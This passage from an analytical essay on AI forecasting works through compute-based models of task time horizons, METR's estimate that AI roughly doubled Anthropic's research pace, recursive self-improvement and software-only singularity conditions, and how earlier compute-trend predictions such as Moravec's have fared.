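The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises, and E is experimental compute, the compute researchers use to test ideas. The constant λ sets how much running more experiments speeds up progress. The constant β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a larger β means each further percentage gain takes more experimental compute. The economist Charles Jones proposed this kind of equation in 1995 to describe research in general.

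Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers' labour out of their model. They think it plausible that compute limits progress more than labour does, and they acknowledge that leaving labour out also simplifies the mathematics. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves algorithms faster and faster without any extra compute.

### From the equations to a delay

Growth rates in this model are logarithmic. Half of fourfold growth is therefore twofold growth, because two years of doubling achieve the same as one year of quadrupling. Writing g for a growth rate, the first equation becomes:

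g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Here γ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation, divided by A, makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, until A^β catches up. If A^β grows faster, the ratio falls. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at the rate where the two grow equally fast:

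g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Because compute has grown so quickly, half of this adjustment takes only months. The last step assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of all research and development (R&D) compute. They then grow at the same rate as the total, g, which gives the paper's main result:

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth if γ is constant. The argument for a constant γ is that the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which this equation allows only if γ stayed the same. F is then a power law, meaning that every doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

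The paper's estimates are 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so the horizon grows at about 0.89 times the rate of compute. If compute grows 3.8-fold a year, the horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth halves, to a little under twofold a year, it doubles every 14 months. Going from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks requires five doublings, so it would take nearly six years instead of nearly three.

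In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues show that their main result would still hold if training and experimental compute grew at different rates, as long as companies split their R&D compute almost evenly between the two. They call such a split plausible, but elsewhere in the paper they assume that training takes only a tenth of R&D compute. In that case, the result holds only if the two kinds of compute grow at similar rates.

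### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models that share algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ a lot in compute but very little in method. They inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

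They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels. At this slope, ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

The points levelled off at the top because the largest models did worse than the line predicts. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the biggest model may have had too little data for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same pretraining loss. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some levelling off remained.

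The fit is good across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It also tests only the first equation, so it doesn't show that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. That link matters because, by the paper's estimates, almost half of the horizon's growth comes from better algorithms. The same framework implies that algorithmic efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year, in line with earlier research, but the 95% confidence interval runs from twofold to 37-fold.

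### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To turn the model into dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information had reported, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that each dollar would buy more computation every year, as it had in the past. On these figures compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. The effect on time horizons is large:

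| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after it begins. Suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that AI would have reached on that day isn't delayed. One due at the start of 2029 slips by a year, to 2030, and one due at the start of 2032 slips by four years, to 2036. The 80% horizon reaches any given task length later than the 50% horizon does, so the slowdown delays it more.

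If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer. When Whitfill and colleagues refitted the data with a curve that lets γ fall as compute grows, the projected delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% success rose from two years to seven. With diminishing returns, each milestone needs more compute, and the extra has to be added while compute is growing slowly. The curve fits only slightly better than the straight line (an R² of 0.972 against 0.949), so the data can barely distinguish a two-year delay from a seven-year one.

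### Adding researchers

Leaving out labour is the model's most questionable simplification, and another appendix puts it back. If L is research labour and α is its weight in algorithmic progress, horizon growth becomes:

g_Y = γ × [g_C + (λ/β) × ((1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L)]

The paper sets α at 0.67 and the growth of OpenAI's staff at 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves while hiring continues, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%, and a seven-month doubling time becomes just under 13 months instead of 14. The difference is small because training compute still counts in full and staff numbers were growing much more slowly than compute. Hiring might slow along with compute, since the same investors pay for both. If it slowed by the same proportion, the original result would hold.

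Todd makes a rougher estimate for 80,000 Hours. If compute available for AI grows by only 50% a year from 2029, he expects progress that used to take two years to take three to five. If the research workforce also grows much more slowly, he thinks it might take five to seven. Todd doesn't derive these ranges from a formula, but the equations with and without labour give similar answers if compute growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year:

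| What slows | Todd's estimate for two years' progress | Calculated from the paper's equations |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 3–5 years | 4.2 years |
| Compute and researchers | 5–7 years | 5.4 years |

The calculated figures assume that the number of researchers either keeps growing 1.6-fold a year or that its growth slows in proportion to compute growth. The match makes Todd's ranges look reasonable, but it isn't independent support for them, because both approaches assume that algorithmic progress needs ever more compute and labour.

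### Comparing the model with 2026

The paper's dates already look too late. Its forecast has time horizons doubling every seven months until growth in compute slows around 2028. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, that trend reaches 40 hours, a working week, in about January 2028. METR's update put the best models at 40 hours in November 2026, 14 months earlier, though on a different set of tasks.

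Faster compute growth can't explain this. Under strict proportionality, cutting the doubling time from seven months to four would require compute growth to rise from 3.8-fold to about tenfold a year, whereas 80,000 Hours puts growth in total compute at threefold. A better explanation is the change in training methods in 2024, which, as Epoch AI notes, coincided with longer thinking. Longer thinking can raise a time horizon, but neither of the model's equations covers it, because the first counts only training and the model's R&D compute excludes the compute used to run models for customers.

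Anthropic is a harder test case for the original model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If the original model is right, growth in experimental compute must have caused the speedup, and we can use the equations to calculate how much growth that would have required.

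Suppose training and experimental compute had both been growing threefold a year, and training compute carried on at that rate. Doubling the pace of progress would then require experimental compute to grow 29-fold a year. The estimate of the speed-up is itself very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The required growth varies enormously over that range:

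| Speed-up in capability growth | Required growth in experimental compute per year |
|---|---|
| 1.1× | 3.8-fold |
| 1.4× | 7.4-fold |
| 2× | 29-fold |
| 2.9× | about 220-fold |

These figures are slightly too low for a single year, because algorithmic progress takes some months to respond to faster growth in compute. They are also based on the assumption that doubling the growth of Anthropic's capability index doubles the growth of its time horizons, which has been only roughly true in the past.

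A 29-fold increase is very hard to believe. If Anthropic's total compute tripled over the year, the share used for experiments would have had to rise from about a tenth to nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing for training or for customers. A 7.4-fold increase is more realistic, since that share would need to grow only about 2.5-fold, for example from 25% to 62%. So strict proportionality might hold if the true speed-up was 1.4 times, but it almost certainly fails if the pace doubled.

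Tadepalli gives a reason to think experimental compute did grow quickly. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Allowing for this, Tadepalli reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's tentative 80% to less than half. Anthropic has published how it divided its compute at one point in time, but to check Tadepalli's explanation, outsiders would need the same figures for at least one other date to measure how fast experimental compute has grown.

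Alternatively, labour may matter more than the original model allows. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of capabilities progress without faster growth in training compute would require algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The first equation in Whitfill and colleagues' paper gives a similar figure, just over 3, but Cotra looks to extra labour for the improvement rather than extra experiments. Assuming that labour and experimental compute matter equally, she calculates that AI would have to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive.

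That is only enough to start the acceleration. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which β represents, so the boost to labour has to keep growing. Cotra thinks it may now need to be about tenfold, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

#### What a slowdown would do now

How much a compute slowdown would delay AGI depends on which explanation is right. If Anthropic's acceleration was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, the horizon may still respond to compute in the same proportion as before. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight, rather than from seven to 14.

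If AI labour caused the acceleration, a compute slowdown would delay AGI less. If effective research labour grows tenfold a year, a fall in compute growth from threefold to 1.5-fold would cut horizon growth by 31% in the equation with labour, compared with 63% under strict proportionality. But AI researchers need compute to run, so a chip shortage would probably slow the growth of this labour as well.

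Even under strict proportionality, faster progress now makes a later slowdown less important, because AI passes more milestones before it begins. The table starts from a three-hour horizon at 80% success in September 2026 and assumes that compute growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold at the start of 2029:

| Task length at 80% success | Doubling time before 2029 | Without a slowdown | With the slowdown |
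|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 4 months | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| Work-month | 7 months | February 2030 | December 2031 |
| Work-year | 4 months | October 2029 | April 2031 |
| Work-year | 7 months | March 2032 | August 2037 |

On the four-month trend, AI can do month-long tasks before the slowdown begins, and the slowdown delays year-long tasks by about a year and a half. On the seven-month trend, the same slowdown delays year-long tasks by more than five years. The starting date matters about as much as the doubling time. If compute growth fell at the start of 2027 instead, AI wouldn't be able to do year-long tasks until September 2034, even on the four-month trend.

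## How AI research done by AI changes the forecast

The recent pace could change if growth in computing power slows, or if AI does more of the research that produces better AI. Better models help researchers find improvements sooner, and those improvements make the next models even more helpful. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). It can begin long before AI works alone, because a coding assistant that saves researchers an hour a day already speeds up work on its successor a little.

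When AI speeds up AI research, "if the recent pace continues" becomes ambiguous. Suppose AI progress was twice as fast in 2026 as in 2024. Extrapolating from the recent past, one forecaster might assume that the 2026 speed will hold, while another might assume that progress will keep speeding up. If AGI is near, their dates for it may be close together, but their dates for ASI can be years apart.

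### Progress measured in years at the old pace

Forecasters can separate how much progress is needed from how fast it happens by measuring progress in years at the old pace. One such year is the improvement that a calendar year brought before AI helped much with research. If going from AGI to ASI requires D such years of progress, and progress runs at s times the old pace, ASI arrives D/s calendar years after AGI. If the pace changes along the way, forecasters have to calculate the time for each stretch separately.

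Suppose the distance is four years at the old pace. The table shows how many months each of those years would take:

| Speed of progress | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| Double the old pace throughout | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| Old pace at first, doubling after each year's worth | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 months |
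| Double at first, doubling after each year's worth | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 11 months |

Over this distance, steady double speed and repeated doubling from the old pace give almost the same answer. But eight years' worth of progress would take four years at steady double speed and just under two with repeated doubling. If the doublings never stopped, any distance would take less than two years. Something would run out first, so a forecaster who expects this kind of growth also needs to estimate when it will end.

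The figure of four is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real distance from AGI to ASI. Anthropic's score on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's chart. METR puts that at 1.9 times the old rate, so a year at the old pace is worth about 15 points. But nobody knows how many points lie between AGI and ASI, or whether the index would still be meaningful at that level. The AI Futures Project defines ASI by comparing the best humans with the median professional, and no benchmark measures that gap across all cognitive tasks.

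### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside estimate of how much the speed of AI progress has changed at one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

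*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access to Anthropic's information as "unprecedented". This access included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

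METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which gives these estimates:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the old pace | Time for four years of old-pace progress |
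|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x | 25 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x | 32 to 17 months |
| Range across methods of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x | 44 to 17 months |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4x | 34 months |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as it would have made in two years at the old pace. The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one analysis. METR gets 1.4x when it uses every developer's models, which is outside that interval, so the choice of data matters at least as much as noise in the scores. METR suggests the results may differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

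Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The newer, unreleased models improve too steeply to fit that pattern. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9x, from the figure of about 1.7x that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

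An acceleration in AI progress reinforces itself only if AI causes it. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The timing fits that last point. Coding agents became much more useful after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a month after the faster period starts in METR's analysis. dprkay expects a further delay before a better model noticeably speeds up research, because training takes time and researchers have to learn to use the new tool. Improvements to pretraining might take three to six months to show up. dprkay guesses that Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double.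 If so, the speed was still rising in the autumn, and a forecast that holds the year's average speed constant would predict too slow a pace.

Hiring is another possible cause. METR's report quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, and by dprkay's count two of them bring up the growth in staff. One ranks it first among the causes, and the other puts it in the top two. Another researcher favours a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

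METR also found that AI could not yet greatly advance the core of model training without people, though researchers had seen "signs of life" that made this look possible before long. The acceleration therefore came from people working with AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this acceleration from increasing over the next year.

#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says the reasons for the 80% guess are missing too. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

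The hidden evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) specifies that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the pace had about doubled.

METR disclosed some possible sources of bias. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Anthropic dropped one planned check, of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety research, before METR reached a conclusion.

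Anthropic's statements are close to METR's figure. In a document published in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but called a factor above 2 "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

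The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks the company has already met it.

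### The AI Futures Project's response

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days after METR's assessment, which they read as implying that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Roughly, a pace of 1.9x is 0.9 above the old one, and 80% of that increase is 0.72, which gives about 1.7x. On this reading, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the fictional timetable in *AI 2027*.

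The group had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026 at under 4%. He had also given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029.

The group then estimated a new date for the SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
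| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model of a software-only singularity | Sometime in 2027 |
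| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Full model, also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out further acceleration from automation, and two of the three still give dates in 2027. The labour-uplift method relies on staff self-reports, which may be too optimistic, although the group also thinks an exponential curve may be too cautious.

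The fourth method extends a recent trend in which each point gained on the index must have raised AI's contribution to software research by more than the point before. If staff reports of past uplift are accurate, this method gives December 2027. If AI made no meaningful contribution a year ago, all of the speed-up has happened since then, and the date is earlier, in July 2027.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd also extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's date and the group's come from the same data, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

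The full model includes the loop and also starts with more capable AI. In the median simulation that passes the filter, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within hours and never recovered. Anthropic's internal models are better than the public ones those agents ran on, but a forecaster who doubts that starting point should give the February date little weight.

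Keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up also treats that number as known. Someone who gave it a 4% chance beforehand would need evidence at least 24 times more likely under a speed-up that large than under a smaller one to raise the chance to 50%. Public estimates, which range from 1.1x to 2.9x, are not such strong evidence. The hidden evidence might be, or the 4% may have been too low. Mowshowitz favours the second explanation. He was surprised by how many people were surprised, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

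Still, they all came to expect a SAR sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down much. They put the chance of AGI, which they call TED-AI, arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. Later that month, in Patel's discussion, Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research was only "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and could come in 2028 or 2029.

#### Holding the speed-up constant or letting it grow

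The group's figure for how much AI speeds up progress rose from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November. The part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in those six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. If it keeps growing at that rate, AI will be speeding up progress about 3.5x by May 2027 and nearly 10x by November 2027.

The lower row of the next table uses METR's estimate for all developers instead. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.4x acceleration, its own contribution is 1.32x. Both rows show how long four years of old-pace progress would take from November 2026:

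| AI's speed-up in November 2026 | If it stays fixed | If it keeps growing as it has since May |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 28 months | 12 months |
| 1.32x | 36 months | 24 months |

The top right figure is close to Cotra's conclusion that a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. That figure requires a high estimate of today's speed-up, a belief that AI caused most of it, and a curve drawn through two uncertain points. With the lower estimate and steady growth in AI's contribution, the four years of progress would still take a year less, but they would last until late 2028. Tadepalli's view that AI caused less than half of the acceleration would have a similar effect, because it puts AI's contribution below 1.45x even if the total is 1.9x.

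### Faster coding and faster research

AI has sped up coding far more than it has sped up AI progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

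Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated what the figure means for research as a whole. He calculates that if each new line of code is as good and as concise as the old ones, standard economic models all imply that coding agents at least double a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Surveys give similar figures. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People can use AI to quickly finish many small tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which adds speed but not much value. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

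AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments and training also need compute. On Cotra's assumption that labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithms improve with the square root of labour. If half of all progress comes from better algorithms and the other half from more training compute, the speed of progress at a labour uplift of u is:

speed = ½ + ½ × √u

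| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | Kwa's minimum, from eight times as much code | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2x | 1.5x |
| 5.8x | The uplift needed for a 1.7x speed-up | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| 12x | Informal reports by Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 3.5x | 2.2x |

On these assumptions, eight times as much code corresponds to progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use the same 1.2 figure for May 2026.

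A 1.7x speed-up is therefore a much stronger claim than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in the spring, explains that a fourfold uplift would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could work four hours for every hour that passed, whether in meetings, thinking or coding. It calls this very unlikely. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as each researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world, and notes that ten ordinary researchers get much less than ten times as much done as one.

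If the pace has nearly doubled, mostly because of AI, then AI has already made Anthropic's researchers around six times as productive, and the staff's reports of 12x are less exaggerated than they seem. If a sixfold gain is not believable, AI probably caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses. The size of that gain is a reason to put AI's share below 80%, though METR saw evidence on this point that outsiders have not.

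### Google DeepMind's evidence

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to the work.

A steady index is consistent with the old pace, and it fits the arithmetic above. If people have to take part in nearly nine changes out of ten, they still limit the speed, and a modest labour uplift would raise the pace by 10% or 20%. An increase that small could easily be lost in the noise of a capability index. If Google DeepMind's experience is typical, what took four years at the old pace still takes about four years, and AI's help with coding barely affects the date of ASI.

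Six weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark doesn't contradict the October figures, because AI can do a large part of that work without making the work as a whole much faster. A faster release schedule doesn't contradict them either, because a company that switches from one large improvement a year to four small ones may be progressing at the same speed.

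The situation may also have changed between the two statements, since Google launched several Gemini 4 models that autumn. Google DeepMind could show whether it did by publishing a new reading of its index. Until then, the October report is the better evidence because it gives a measured rate.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be right about themselves. Anthropic may use better coding models internally or give its agents more freedom. Or its speed-up may come from reinforcement learning that other companies adopted earlier, as nostalgebraist suspects. If better tools explain the difference, Google DeepMind should speed up within months as its own models improve. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should slow and Google DeepMind's should stay the same.

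### Compute and data as limits

Even if AI does all the research labour, the loop could stall because experiments need chips. In a software-only singularity, it wouldn't stall for that reason. In Patel's discussion, Ege Erdil describes such a singularity as one where AI improves by many orders of magnitude, with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data, before progress fizzles out.

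The equation with labour from the paper by Whitfill and colleagues gives a condition for this. Suppose compute stops growing and AI does all the research. Each improvement in algorithms then has two opposite effects, because it provides more AI labour but also leaves harder ideas to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if:

m > 1 / (α × λ/β)

Here m is the percentage by which research labour grows when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, α is the weight of labour in research, and λ/β measures how well extra research effort holds up as ideas get harder to find. With the paper's values of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, m must exceed 1.57, so each doubling of efficiency must triple the effective amount of research labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, each doubling must more than quadruple that amount.

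Part of that increase comes automatically. If algorithms that are twice as efficient also halve the computing power needed to run AI, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The remaining factor, about 1.5 in the first case and a little over 2 in the second, has to come from each AI researcher doing better work. Nobody has measured this well, and the estimate of λ/β is also rough. Some plausible values lead to an explosion and others to a fizzle, which is why informed people can disagree so widely about which to expect.

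The equation also assumes that more labour always helps somewhat, however little compute there is. But limited compute could cap the speedup entirely. For example, a company might be able to run only enough experiments to improve algorithms three times as fast as before, no matter how many AI researchers it has. If half of progress comes from algorithms, overall progress could then be at most twice as fast as before, and four years of progress at the old pace would take at least two years.

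Slower growth in compute would lower that ceiling further, because the old pace of progress depended on compute multiplying every year. If limits on chip production halve compute growth from 2029, as 80,000 Hours thinks possible, AI's contribution would have to double the resulting slower pace just to restore the old one. The loop may therefore matter more before 2029 than after.

AI labour also costs money. dprkay notes that AI spending by OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of use doubled between July 10 and August 15, to about $7,500 a day. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the list price, dprkay thinks the company could afford only a few more doublings. Using the models more efficiently might delay that limit by a few months.

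#### Data from outside the lab

The other limit Erdil describes is real data, as opposed to data that AI generates. People who doubt the step from SAR to TED-AI often cite this limit too. However fast AI research becomes, records of how factories ran or how patients fared can't be collected until those events have happened.

Patel answers critics of recursive self-improvement with a study he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, spending tens of thousands of dollars or more on computing, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because people filtered it better and learned to generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in any other field, so AI that replaced those researchers could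 keep improving the data.

The study weakens the objection for pretraining, but it provides little evidence about skills that hardly appear in text. Kokotajlo expects the need for so much data to "melt away" once AI research speeds up, because the automated researchers will find ways for AI to learn from less. The forecast for AGI then depends on AI quickly making a discovery that nobody has made yet.

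### What the different views imply for ASI dates

Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence is not strong enough for high confidence. According to Patel, the two still agree on a lot, including that even the lower probability calls for a plan.

A software-only singularity would change the wait for ASI enormously. Erdil's rough description is ten years of progress in six months, or twenty times the old pace. Patel's own forecast, which fits the progress from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-6 (2026) into a single year, is about six times the old pace. To compare these with the measured speeds, suppose AGI arrives in January 2030 and ASI is four years of old-pace progress away:

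| Speed after AGI | Whose evidence or view | ASI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Google DeepMind's October report | January 2034 |
| 1.9x | METR's main estimate for Anthropic, held constant | February 2032 |
| 6x | Patel | September 2030 |
| 20x | Erdil's description of a software-only singularity | March 2030 |

The faster AI progresses, the less the distance to ASI affects the forecast. If ASI is eight years away at the old pace instead of four, the first date moves four years later and the third only eight months later. A forecaster who expects a software-only singularity can therefore treat the date of AGI, or even of the SAR, as nearly the date of ASI. One who expects the old pace to hold must also estimate the distance, and has little evidence for doing so.

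The first two rows probably understate the speed somewhat. Google DeepMind and METR measured companies that still depend on people, whereas AGI could, by definition, do almost all of the research. Even if experiments are strictly limited, removing people from the research should raise the pace above its 2026 level. We can't tell by how much from the acceleration in 2026, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x is consistent with both a feedback loop that will explode and one that will level off at 2x.

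The AI Futures Project's forecasts put the whole sequence much earlier. If TED-AI arrives at the end of 2027, which the group considers about as likely as not, ASI would follow by the end of 2031 at the old pace, by early 2030 at 1.9 times that pace, and during 2028 at six times that pace. Davidson's simplified model gives superintelligence in about a year if a software-only singularity happens. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a probability that doesn't depend on that condition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of it as a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

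Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years. In that case, ASI would arrive before 2030, but in most other cases it would come much later. If full automation arrives at his median of 2040, the same invented gap of four years would put ASI in 2044 at the old pace or 2042 at double speed. A single median date would hide the chance of ASI this decade, which may matter more for planning than whether the later date is 2042 or 2044.

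## How earlier trend-based forecasts have fared

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used trends in computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, but we can check whether the trends continued. Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue can be checked much sooner, and since 2025 many have been too low.

### Dates based on the price of computing

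In the early 1970s most AI researchers thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then working on computer vision, found the machines hopelessly slow even for that. He estimated how many operations per second would match the brain, then used the falling price of computing to work out when a machine could do as many. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec describes how his dates changed:

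| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | What would provide them | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo programme | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with as much effort as weapons laboratories received | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

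The first two dates depended on huge projects that never happened. The other two assumed only that computing would keep getting cheaper. Moravec's last target required a hundred times more computing per dollar than the one before, but the date barely moved because prices had started to fall faster.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better hardware. Computing did keep getting cheaper. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does roughly 300 trillion operations per second in typical training, three times Moravec's highest estimate of what running a human-level mind requires, though it costs far more than $1,000. Yet nobody can run AGI on an H100. Developers also need enormous amounts of computing power to train such a mind, and they have obtained it partly by spending more each year, which a trend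 in prices leaves out.

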